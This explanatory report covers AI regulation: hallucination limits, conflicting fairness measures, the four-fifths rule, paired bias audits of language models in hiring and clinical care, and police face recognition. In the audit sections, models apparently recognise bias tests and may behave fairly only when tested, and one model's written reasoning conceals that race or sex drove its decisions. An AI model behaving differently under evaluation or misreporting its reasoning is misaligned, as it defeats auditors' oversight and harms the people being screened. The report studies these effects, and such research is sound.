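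Hospitals also need to record what happens after an error. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 16 clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final records. In another 118 consultations, the patient's existing risk was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. The number of harmful outputs alone would have led hospitals to expect a worse result, and patients' outcomes alone might never have revealed the harmful advice.

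Monitoring helps patients only if somebody can act on what it finds. In November 2026 ECRI announced that it would work with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines and devices regulator, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide in advance how to spot failures and who has the authority to switch a device off. For a discharge tool, that person should be able to do so without the vendor's consent, and wards need enough staff to write summaries by hand while the tool is off.

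### What a regulator could ask for today

A regulator could already require developers to run the test in the model requirement, even if it expected many tools to fail. In the two best experiments that Asgari and colleagues ran, each with 25 notes, GPT-4 produced one major hallucination in one and two in the other, far above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Newer models may do much better, but a test on 25 or even 300 cases would be too small to show that they meet the limit.

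A regulator could start by allowing major hallucinations in at most 1 in 100 summaries, then tighten the limit as evidence accumulates. A developer could show that it meets the initial limit with 299 summaries that contain no major hallucinations. But at exactly 1 in 100, the Dutch hospital would have about ten drafts with a major hallucination every week, and the regulator would be relying on doctors to catch them.

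The regulator should receive the test plan before the developer runs the test, and the results afterwards even if the tool fails. Independent doctors should check recent, private records from hospitals that did not help develop the tool. The developer should publish the exact software version, the number of summaries tested, the number of errors of each kind and the number of times the tool abstained. It should also give hospitals notice before changing the software.

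Medical-device regulators may lack the power to require all these conditions. Mehri and colleagues say the Dutch tool is not a medical device under European rules because it supports documentation, not diagnosis or treatment. A health service can still write the same conditions into its purchasing contracts, as Ontario's buyers could have done when they chose AI scribes.

A regulator should not accept this kind of test as sufficient for a system that controls machinery continuously, however well the model performs. Nearly 3,000 error-free summaries can support a limit of 1 error in 1,000, but showing that a system meets even the lowest level for continuous operation in IEC 61508 would take 34 years of running without a failure. The regulator should require a simpler safeguard that engineers can verify without relying on the model.

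## How a limit on bias could be written and tested

A test for hallucination counts a tool's errors and compares the total with a limit. A test for discriminatory bias has to compare groups, so whoever writes the limit must first choose a fairness measure. The common measures conflict with one another, and most of them need data on race, sex or health that employers and hospitals often lack.

### Five fairness measures

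Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who seem likely to reoffend. It assesses 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and researchers check two years later who reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 400 | 760 |

Four of the measures are shares of these numbers.

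| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged ÷ everyone | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | Flagged non-reoffenders ÷ all non-reoffenders | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | Unflagged reoffenders ÷ all reoffenders | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | Flagged reoffenders ÷ everyone flagged | 80% | 80% |

A rule can require any of these figures to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal selection rates "statistical parity", equal predictive values "predictive parity", and equal rates of both kinds of error "error rate balance".

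The remaining measure, unchanged output, requires that *f*(*x*, A) = *f*(*x*, B) for every file *x*, where *f*(*x*, A) is the tool's output for that file when the defendant belongs to group A. Testers can check this without knowing who reoffended, because they only have to run each file twice, once for each group.

The tool in the example looks fair by its predictive value, since a flag is right 80% of the time in both groups, but unfair by its false positive rate, which is four times as high in group A.

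### Why the measures conflict

No redesign could close that gap while the predictive value stayed at 80% and the false negative rate at 20% in both groups. Chouldechova shows why with an equation that holds for any tool. Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The derivation starts with the share of the whole group that the tool flags correctly, which is *p*(1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 0.8, that is 0.2/0.8, or one false flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying *p*(1 − FNR) by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the whole group that the tool flags wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

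Group A has a base rate of 0.5, so its false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Group B has a base rate of 0.2, so its false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

The court could equalise one measure by giving up another. If it lowered group A's false positive rate to 5% and kept the predictive value at 80%, the tool could flag only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders, missing 80% of them. If the court instead raised group B's false positive rate to 20%, only half the flags in that group would be right. Equal selection rates would be harder still. If the tool flagged 500 people in group B, at least 300 of the flags would be wrong, because only 200 people in that group reoffend.

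The same conflict explains a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that courts used in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that it rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating had about the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova found that both were right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With those base rates, even a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

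Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not.

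One equation shows why these conditions conflict. Let *x* be the average score for people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score for people who do. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, only one value of *p* solves this equation, so two groups with the same *x* and *y* must have the same base rate.

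A tool can therefore meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, so a court could not avoid the conflict by going back to human judges.

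A limit on bias is still possible under the theorem, because the limit can permit a gap. With base rates of 42% and 40%, the tool in the example would have false positive rates of about 14.5% and 13.3%, a difference that a rule could easily allow. But when base rates differ, nobody can obey a rule that requires equality on every measure.

### Who bears the errors

Choosing a measure means deciding which errors matter most. Suppose defendants flagged as high risk serve 12 months and others serve 2, and that people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 4 months in group A and 2.5 in group B. Equal false positive rates would remove this difference. Equal false negative rates would mean the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, which matters to their future victims. Equal predictive values mainly help the judge, who can interpret a flag the same way for defendants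 in either group.

The same error can also help or harm someone, depending on what the flag leads to. US federal probation officers use a risk score to decide who needs support to stay out of trouble, so the person who loses most may be someone the tool fails to flag.

A hiring screen benefits the applicants who pass it. Requiring equal false negative rates keeps capable applicants in one group from being wrongly rejected more often than those in another. False positives, the unqualified applicants who pass, harm the employer and, in a hospital, patients. Requiring equal selection rates goes further, because an employer must then offset a difference in qualifications between groups even if it did not cause that difference. People who blame the difference on unequal schooling may support this requirement, but those who think employers should answer only for their own decisions will not.

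The false negative rate seems the best measure for a hiring screener, because capable applicants who are rejected have the strongest complaint. It is also among the hardest to calculate, because employers, like lenders, lack data on the people they turn away.

### The four-fifths rule

Calculating selection rates requires only a count of who applied and who passed, which helps to explain why US regulators have relied on them. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The career-break rule in the earlier nursing example passes 60% of men and 40% of women, so the women's rate is 0.67 of the men's, below the 0.8 threshold.

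An employer can keep using a test with a low ratio if it justifies the test with a study of its validity and of alternatives with less adverse impact. A ratio above 0.8 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the difference in selection rates is both statistically and practically significant.

Federal agencies usually apply the rule to the whole hiring process. If an AI screener rejected too many women and interviewers then favoured the remaining women, the final figures could look balanced. A minimum requirement for AI should test the screener separately, because the women it rejects never reach an interview.

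The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.92, which meets the rule. But the second group fails the check five times as often as the first.

The rule may not remain federal guidance for much longer. The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of an employer's likely intent. It argues that such liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Under the opinion, courts could still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

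Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC aimed to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply them. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

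### How many people a test needs

The four-fifths rule is unreliable when few people apply. Suppose a screener passes 20% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run. If 50 people from each group apply, the lower pass rate will fall below four-fifths of the higher one by chance about 56% of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group, this happens about 1% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* finds that the rule also misses many real cases of discrimination.

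A significance test deals with chance more carefully, but it needs a lot of data. If the true selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed from each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups have equal rates. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size, which is called its power. For selection rates of 10% and 8%, exactly at the four-fifths line, *n* is 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group.

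The problem is worse for people who belong to several groups at once, such as older Black women with a disability. Two sexes, six racial groups, two age bands and disability status produce 48 combinations. Suppose one combination makes up 2% of applicants and has a selection rate of 8%, while the combination with the highest selection rate makes up 40% and has a rate of 10%. An employer would need about 77,000 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing all the other combinations with the highest-rate one would also produce two or three false alarms on average, even if the screener treated everyone alike. Guarding against these would further raise the number of applicants needed.

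Vendors can pool results from every employer that uses the same tool, and the guidelines allow evidence from longer periods and from similar uses elsewhere. But pooled results can hide a fault at one employer, for instance if its job description leads the tool to penalise career breaks.

The developer should have to show that the tool is within the limit, as in a non-inferiority trial. If a screener passes 10% of both groups, the developer needs to test about 2,200 people from each to have an 80% chance, as before, of showing with 95% confidence that the ratio of pass rates is above 0.8. If it passes half of both groups, about 250 from each are enough.

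### Paired tests for language models

A paired test requires fewer people because it gives the tool the same file twice, changing only a detail that signals a protected trait. In a 2004 study, economists Bertrand and Mullainathan tested human employers by sending matched fictitious résumés with different names to companies in Boston and Chicago. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the method to 14 language models. Each model plays a hiring manager, reads a job posting and an applicant's profile, and answers "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

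Suppose testers run 1,000 files twice, once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name. Forty files pass only with the White-sounding name and 20 only with the Black-sounding one. The gap in pass rates is 2 percentage points, and an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. With two separate groups of 1,000 people and pass rates of 10% and 8%, the same gap would not be statistically significant. Pairing removes the differences between applicants, so the test can detect a smaller effect.

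The average gap can hide individual harm. If 30 files had passed only with the first name and another 30 only with the second, the gap would be zero, yet the results for 60 applicants would have differed between the two versions. Some of these differences might be random, which testers can check by rerunning unchanged files. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) recommends comparing individual files as well as averages, and sending the most unstable cases to a person.

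Results also change with the prompt. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites research in which hiring patterns by race, ethnicity and gender varied with the prompt template. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes work by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between ratings and rankings affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

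A likely reason is that only ratings allow ties. A model that rates two identical nurses separately can give both 8 out of 10. If it has to rank them, a slight preference or a tendency to choose the first file determines which nurse ranks higher. A hospital should therefore test the format it will actually use, then reword the prompt and reverse the order of the files to see whether the result holds.

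Names are an imperfect substitute for race because they also carry other information. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four language models what the names in its test suggested. The models identified the intended race every time, but they also associated names with social status and familiarity, and none read a White-coded name as lower status. A model that favours White-coded names might therefore be responding to race, class or both. The paper notes that separating the two would require a different experiment that holds perceived status constant.

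Another weakness of tests with few names is that their results may not hold for other names from the same groups. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a test that used profiles of startup founders from six origin groups, with three names for each sex in each group. Combining the 36 names with two levels of education and three university countries produced 216 profiles, and the researchers ran each one 25 times. Those 5,400 runs measure the model's response to these 36 names precisely, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to other Kurdish or Latinx names. ChatGPT generated the names, and the researchers did not check how people perceived them.

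Testers can use dialect instead, for example by rewriting an applicant's cover letter in African American English. But rewriting can change the tone or meaning, so someone who speaks both dialects should check that the two letters make the same claims. Names don't indicate disability, so testers usually have to add a statement about it to the file.

Removing names does not make a tool fair either. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés in which every applicant listed the same languages. The models still inferred applicants' demographic background from the remaining prose about 76% of the time overall.

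The most important limitation of a paired test is that it is designed to detect only disparate treatment. A screener that penalises career breaks can pass, because changing the name from John to Joan leaves the break in the file. Equal output is also the wrong goal for some medical tools, since a patient's sex should affect which diagnoses a doctor considers for abdominal pain.

A good result can also stop being valid when the provider changes the model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that writing dozens of matched résumés for each type of job is too slow to repeat whenever a developer retrains a model. It therefore proposes one automated process that generates the résumés and calculates the fairness measures.

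### Data on race and health

To measure disparate impact, an employer has to know each real applicant's group. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. An employer can therefore compare men with women fairly easily, but needs a specific legal basis to compare disabled applicants with others.

The AI Act originally gave such permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Orrick explains that the 2026 Omnibus extended it to other AI models and systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new Article 4a, which also covers companies that use AI systems. Organisations may use sensitive data only if detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must protect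 the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonyms and access controls, keep them from other parties, and record why they needed them. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions affect which tests are possible. A paired test with fictional applicants needs no sensitive data, so a provider that wants to use such data has to explain why a paired test is not enough. The best explanation is that a paired test cannot measure disparate impact. The ban on access by other parties protects applicants' privacy, but, read literally, it could also keep the data from an independent auditor, who would then have to rely on the provider's calculations. Because the provider must delete the data, it may need to collect them again after a later update.

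According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. Under Article 4a, the wider permission creates no duty to check for bias. A company that wants to avoid finding a gap can therefore choose not to collect the data, unless another rule requires it to check.

US federal guidelines have taken the opposite approach. They tell employers to keep records of a hiring test's effect by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer hasn't kept this data and has too few workers from a group, the guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact. But in July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the workforce reports that employers file with it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require employers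 to collect such data, and that the data can help either side in a lawsuit.

Without these records, an auditor might guess applicants' race from their surnames and postcodes, but wrong guesses make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a screening tool passes 20% of one group and 14% of another, a ratio of 0.70, which breaks the four-fifths rule. If one in five people in each labelled group really belongs to the other, the pass rates will appear to be 18.8% and 15.2%, a ratio of 0.81, and the tool will seem to comply.

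### A model requirement for a hiring screener

A requirement for a tool that screens applications for nursing posts could combine several measures, because each one misses faults that another can catch.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The limits apply to the tool's recommendation to pass or reject an applicant, before a recruiter sees it. |
| Job-relatedness | On fresh applications, the tool's scores predict which applicants trained assessors judge to be qualified. The assessors see neither names nor scores. |
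| Selection rates | Each sex, racial group and age band has a pass rate of at least four fifths of the highest rate in its category. The same limit applies to applicants with and without a disability. |
| Justified gaps | A tool may miss the selection-rate limit only if an independent reviewer finds that the features behind the gap predict performance and that no equally accurate method has a smaller gap. |
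| Wrongful rejections | The share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects differs by at most 5 percentage points between groups. |
| Paired test | Across 2,000 files, changing only the signs of a protected trait changes the pass rate by at most 1 percentage point. The test uses at least 50 names for each group, the working prompt and five rewordings. |
| Confidence | For each limit, the test rules out a result worse than the limit with 95% confidence. |
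| Small groups | The vendor pools results across employers and publishes the range of uncertainty for any group too small to test. |
| Repetition | The vendor repeats the paired test after any change to the model or prompt. Employers repeat the other tests every year. |

The limit on wrongful rejections probably takes the most work to test. If the tool rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both groups, showing that the gap between the groups is below 5 percentage points takes about 800 qualified applicants from each. If half of all applicants are qualified, assessors have to read about 1,600 applications per group, including many that the tool rejected. The paired test takes less work, because 2,000 files are enough if changing the name alters about 3% of the results and favours neither group.

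The career-break rule would fail this requirement even though it passes the paired test. Its ratio of 0.67 is too low, and if nurses who have taken breaks are equally good at the job, it rejects a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Adding points to women's scores would raise the ratio, but the tool would then fail the paired test. Dropping the career-break penalty could satisfy both limits.

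The requirement sets no limit on differences in false positive rates or predictive values, because adding such limits could make it impossible to meet. The limits it does contain can also conflict. If 50% of one group and 35% of another are qualified, a tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates will have a selection ratio of 0.70. The reviewer must then decide whether the gap reflects real differences in skill or a poor definition of "qualified".

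Choosing that definition is the largest judgement the requirement leaves open. Assessors may share the biases of the people who made past hiring decisions, and even with names hidden they can still see a career break or an unfamiliar university. Supervisors' ratings of nurses after a year in the job would be better evidence, but they can also be biased and exist only for people the hospital hired. The numerical limits also require judgement. An employer could defend a gap of 3 points or 8, and no formula can determine how many wrongful rejections justify a longer test.

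People also disagree about how strong a justification must be. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that it does, and hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job. On that view, the model requirement demands too much, because it makes the employer prove the link before anyone has shown that the tool is arbitrary.

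A US employer that used the requirement would have to be careful about its reasons for changing a tool, because the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. But the Office also accepts that refusing an equally effective method with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination. The safest course is therefore to treat a low ratio as a reason to investigate, and to remove a feature only when the evidence shows that it does not predict performance.

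## What bias audits of AI systems have found

Recent audits of language models usually find that changing a person's race or sex has a small effect on the answer, or none distinguishable from chance. Older models showed clearer preferences, at first for White and male job applicants and later for Black and female ones. By far the largest racial gaps in recent tests came from the face-search software that British police use.

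### Pain, scans and dental X-rays

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports a November 2026 audit of 58,080 answers from 17 models. The researchers presented each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, using either a label or just a name. They compared the answers with those for a White man with the same symptoms.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction, and in all six the model either rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered the Black patient opioids more often.

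Human doctors have shown larger gaps. The audit cites a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. In 229 of 238 comparisons, the audit's own results rule out a difference of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. One model recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%. Moving one of Google's Gemma models from a local computer to a commercial service raised its share of high doses by about 25 percentage points, although the software, numerical precision and prompt format changed at the same time. The audit used a single prompt and mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

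Asking a model to reason step by step can also affect an audit's results. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Across the study, a racial group had significantly lower accuracy in ten results, and in four of them that group was Black patients. An even split among the four racial groups would be 2.5 each, so this is only weak evidence that the models do worst for Black patients.

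A large audit can also find differences too small to matter. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better prognosis than men, a statistically significant difference of 0.043 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex.

### Homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients

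An earlier audit found much larger effects for descriptions other than race. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without a social description and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "homeless" or "high-income". Each model answered four questions about every version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

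The biggest differences concerned mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was homeless, and 41% more likely when the patient was a transgender man. High-income patients were more likely to get advanced scans. Across all nine models, Black patients and several other groups were marked as urgent more often, by less than 2 percentage points. For Black patients, this is the opposite of the usual human bias.

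*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that the final version of the study, published in 2025, used 1,000 cases, half of them real, and 32 versions of each. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups. This is far more than the increases in the first version, probably because the figures use different baselines. The researchers found no clinical justification for the differences.

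These models date from 2024 or earlier, but another audit cited in the pain study found a similar pattern. A history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. The pain and radiology audits varied only race and sex, so they can't show whether newer models still treat homeless or transgender patients differently. Income and homelessness are not protected traits under most discrimination laws, so a bias limit based on those laws could miss some of the largest effects.

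### Answers that change for no reason

Some audits count how often a model changes its answer when details about the patient are changed. In an emergency triage audit by the researchers who ran the pain study, switching the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) found that adding demographic details to 150 medical exam questions changed about a fifth of the answers from six models.

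Language models also change their answers when nothing about the patient changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing its description. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs compared. The figure was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for warnings about controlled drugs. Averages for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A change rate of 9.9% might therefore involve no bias. A rate of 43.8% is harder to explain without bias, although the two studies used different tasks.

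A change rate no higher than this background level does not rule out bias either. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of admitting a particular patient described as White and a 60% chance of admitting the same patient described as Black. Two answers for the White version will differ half the time, and so will a pair with one answer for each version. The auditor can detect the bias only by counting how often the model admits one version but not the other, separately for each version. In 100 Black-White pairs, the model will admit only the Black version in about 30 and only the White version in about 20.

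### How hiring preferences reversed

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the newest hiring results. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models answered yes or no on whether to shortlist an applicant, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

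A model might appear unbiased in an audit because it recognises the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, which cut that figure to 2%. They still found no significant racial preference. For hiring, they could rule out even a small penalty in the rankings, but the loan and emergency results were less precise.

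Earlier models gave different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compares 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, using 24,024 pairs of applicants for race and twice as many for sex. The table shows the difference between groups in how often five of the models would have offered applicants a phone interview.

| Model | Gap by race, in percentage points | Gap by sex, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
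| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's racial gap was somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that researchers found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. No model released after it significantly favoured White or male applicants. Among these newer models, a small Llama model had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

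Other researchers found the same reversal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado of 22 models, nearly all of which favoured women across 70 professions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covers six models and three tasks. All 22 gender biases reported there favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities.

### Why added context brings bias back

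Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple bias test and fail a more realistic one. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology. With a short prompt that told the model not to discriminate, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero.

The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, while keeping the instruction not to discriminate. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

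The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their written explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent race or sex, yet its reasoning never mentioned either.

A stricter standard can widen the gap between groups without strengthening the model's underlying preference. Suppose a model in effect adds 0.1 points to one group's scores. This changes the decision only for applicants in that group who would otherwise miss the threshold by 0.1 points or less. The gap will be tiny if nearly everyone passes comfortably and larger if many applicants score close to the threshold.

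This can explain why the size of a gap varies, but not why its direction reversed. The most likely cause of the reversal is a change in the second stage of training, when developers teach a model to avoid the prejudices it picked up from its training text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests that this stage may overcorrect. Comparing a model before and after that stage, with the same original training data, would be a good test of this idea.

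The format of the question might also affect the results. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models allocate charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but the first applicant in a list gained an average of 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race.

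Some apparent reversals come from mistakes in the audit. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks compared Black and White names that had appeared on different applications, and rewording the prompt seemed to cut the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

### A correction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They gave the model texts about Black and White people, averaged the numbers for each group, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that corresponds to race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

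As the model processes a résumé, the correction sets the value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the value would be set to 2 for every applicant. The rest of the calculation continues as before, but with much less information about race or gender.

In four open models, the correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

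An employer that rents a closed model cannot make this change because it has no access to the model's internal numbers, but the developer could. Like a paired test, the correction addresses only disparate treatment, so a penalty for career breaks would probably remain.

### What followed the police tests

The National Physical Laboratory's tests of the police face-search algorithm found much larger gaps than the hiring audits did. At the lower threshold described earlier, false matches were more than 100 times as common for Black people as for White people.

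The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, learned of the bias only about a week before the Home Office published the results in December 2025. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

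The Home Office reported on the same day that the laboratory had also tested an algorithm from the company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the Home Office as finding "no statistically significant" bias in its replacement algorithm. The error rates may still differ between groups, because a small test can miss a real gap.

Police use of facial recognition may expand in the meantime. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* describes a ten-week consultation on wider access to face searches, including searches of passport and driving licence photographs. Searching passport photographs could falsely match people who have never had contact with the police.

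The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that the laboratory tested Apollo 4 with the same methods and data it had used for an NEC system in 2023. Police forces can therefore compare the two products directly, which is rarely possible with hiring software.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists no requirement to meet a particular limit on bias.

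Even these modest duties have proved hard to enforce. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

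The main weakness is that the city depends on employers to identify themselves. If a company publishes no audit, officials can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or simply doesn't use AI. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Officials could instead ask vendors which New York employers use their tools.

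The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois law, by contrast, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required notice since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### The case against Workday

Lawsuits can reach employers and vendors that audit laws miss. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants. The court held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that used its tools, though it was not an employment agency, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If that ruling stands, a vendor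 can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that its customers make the final decisions.

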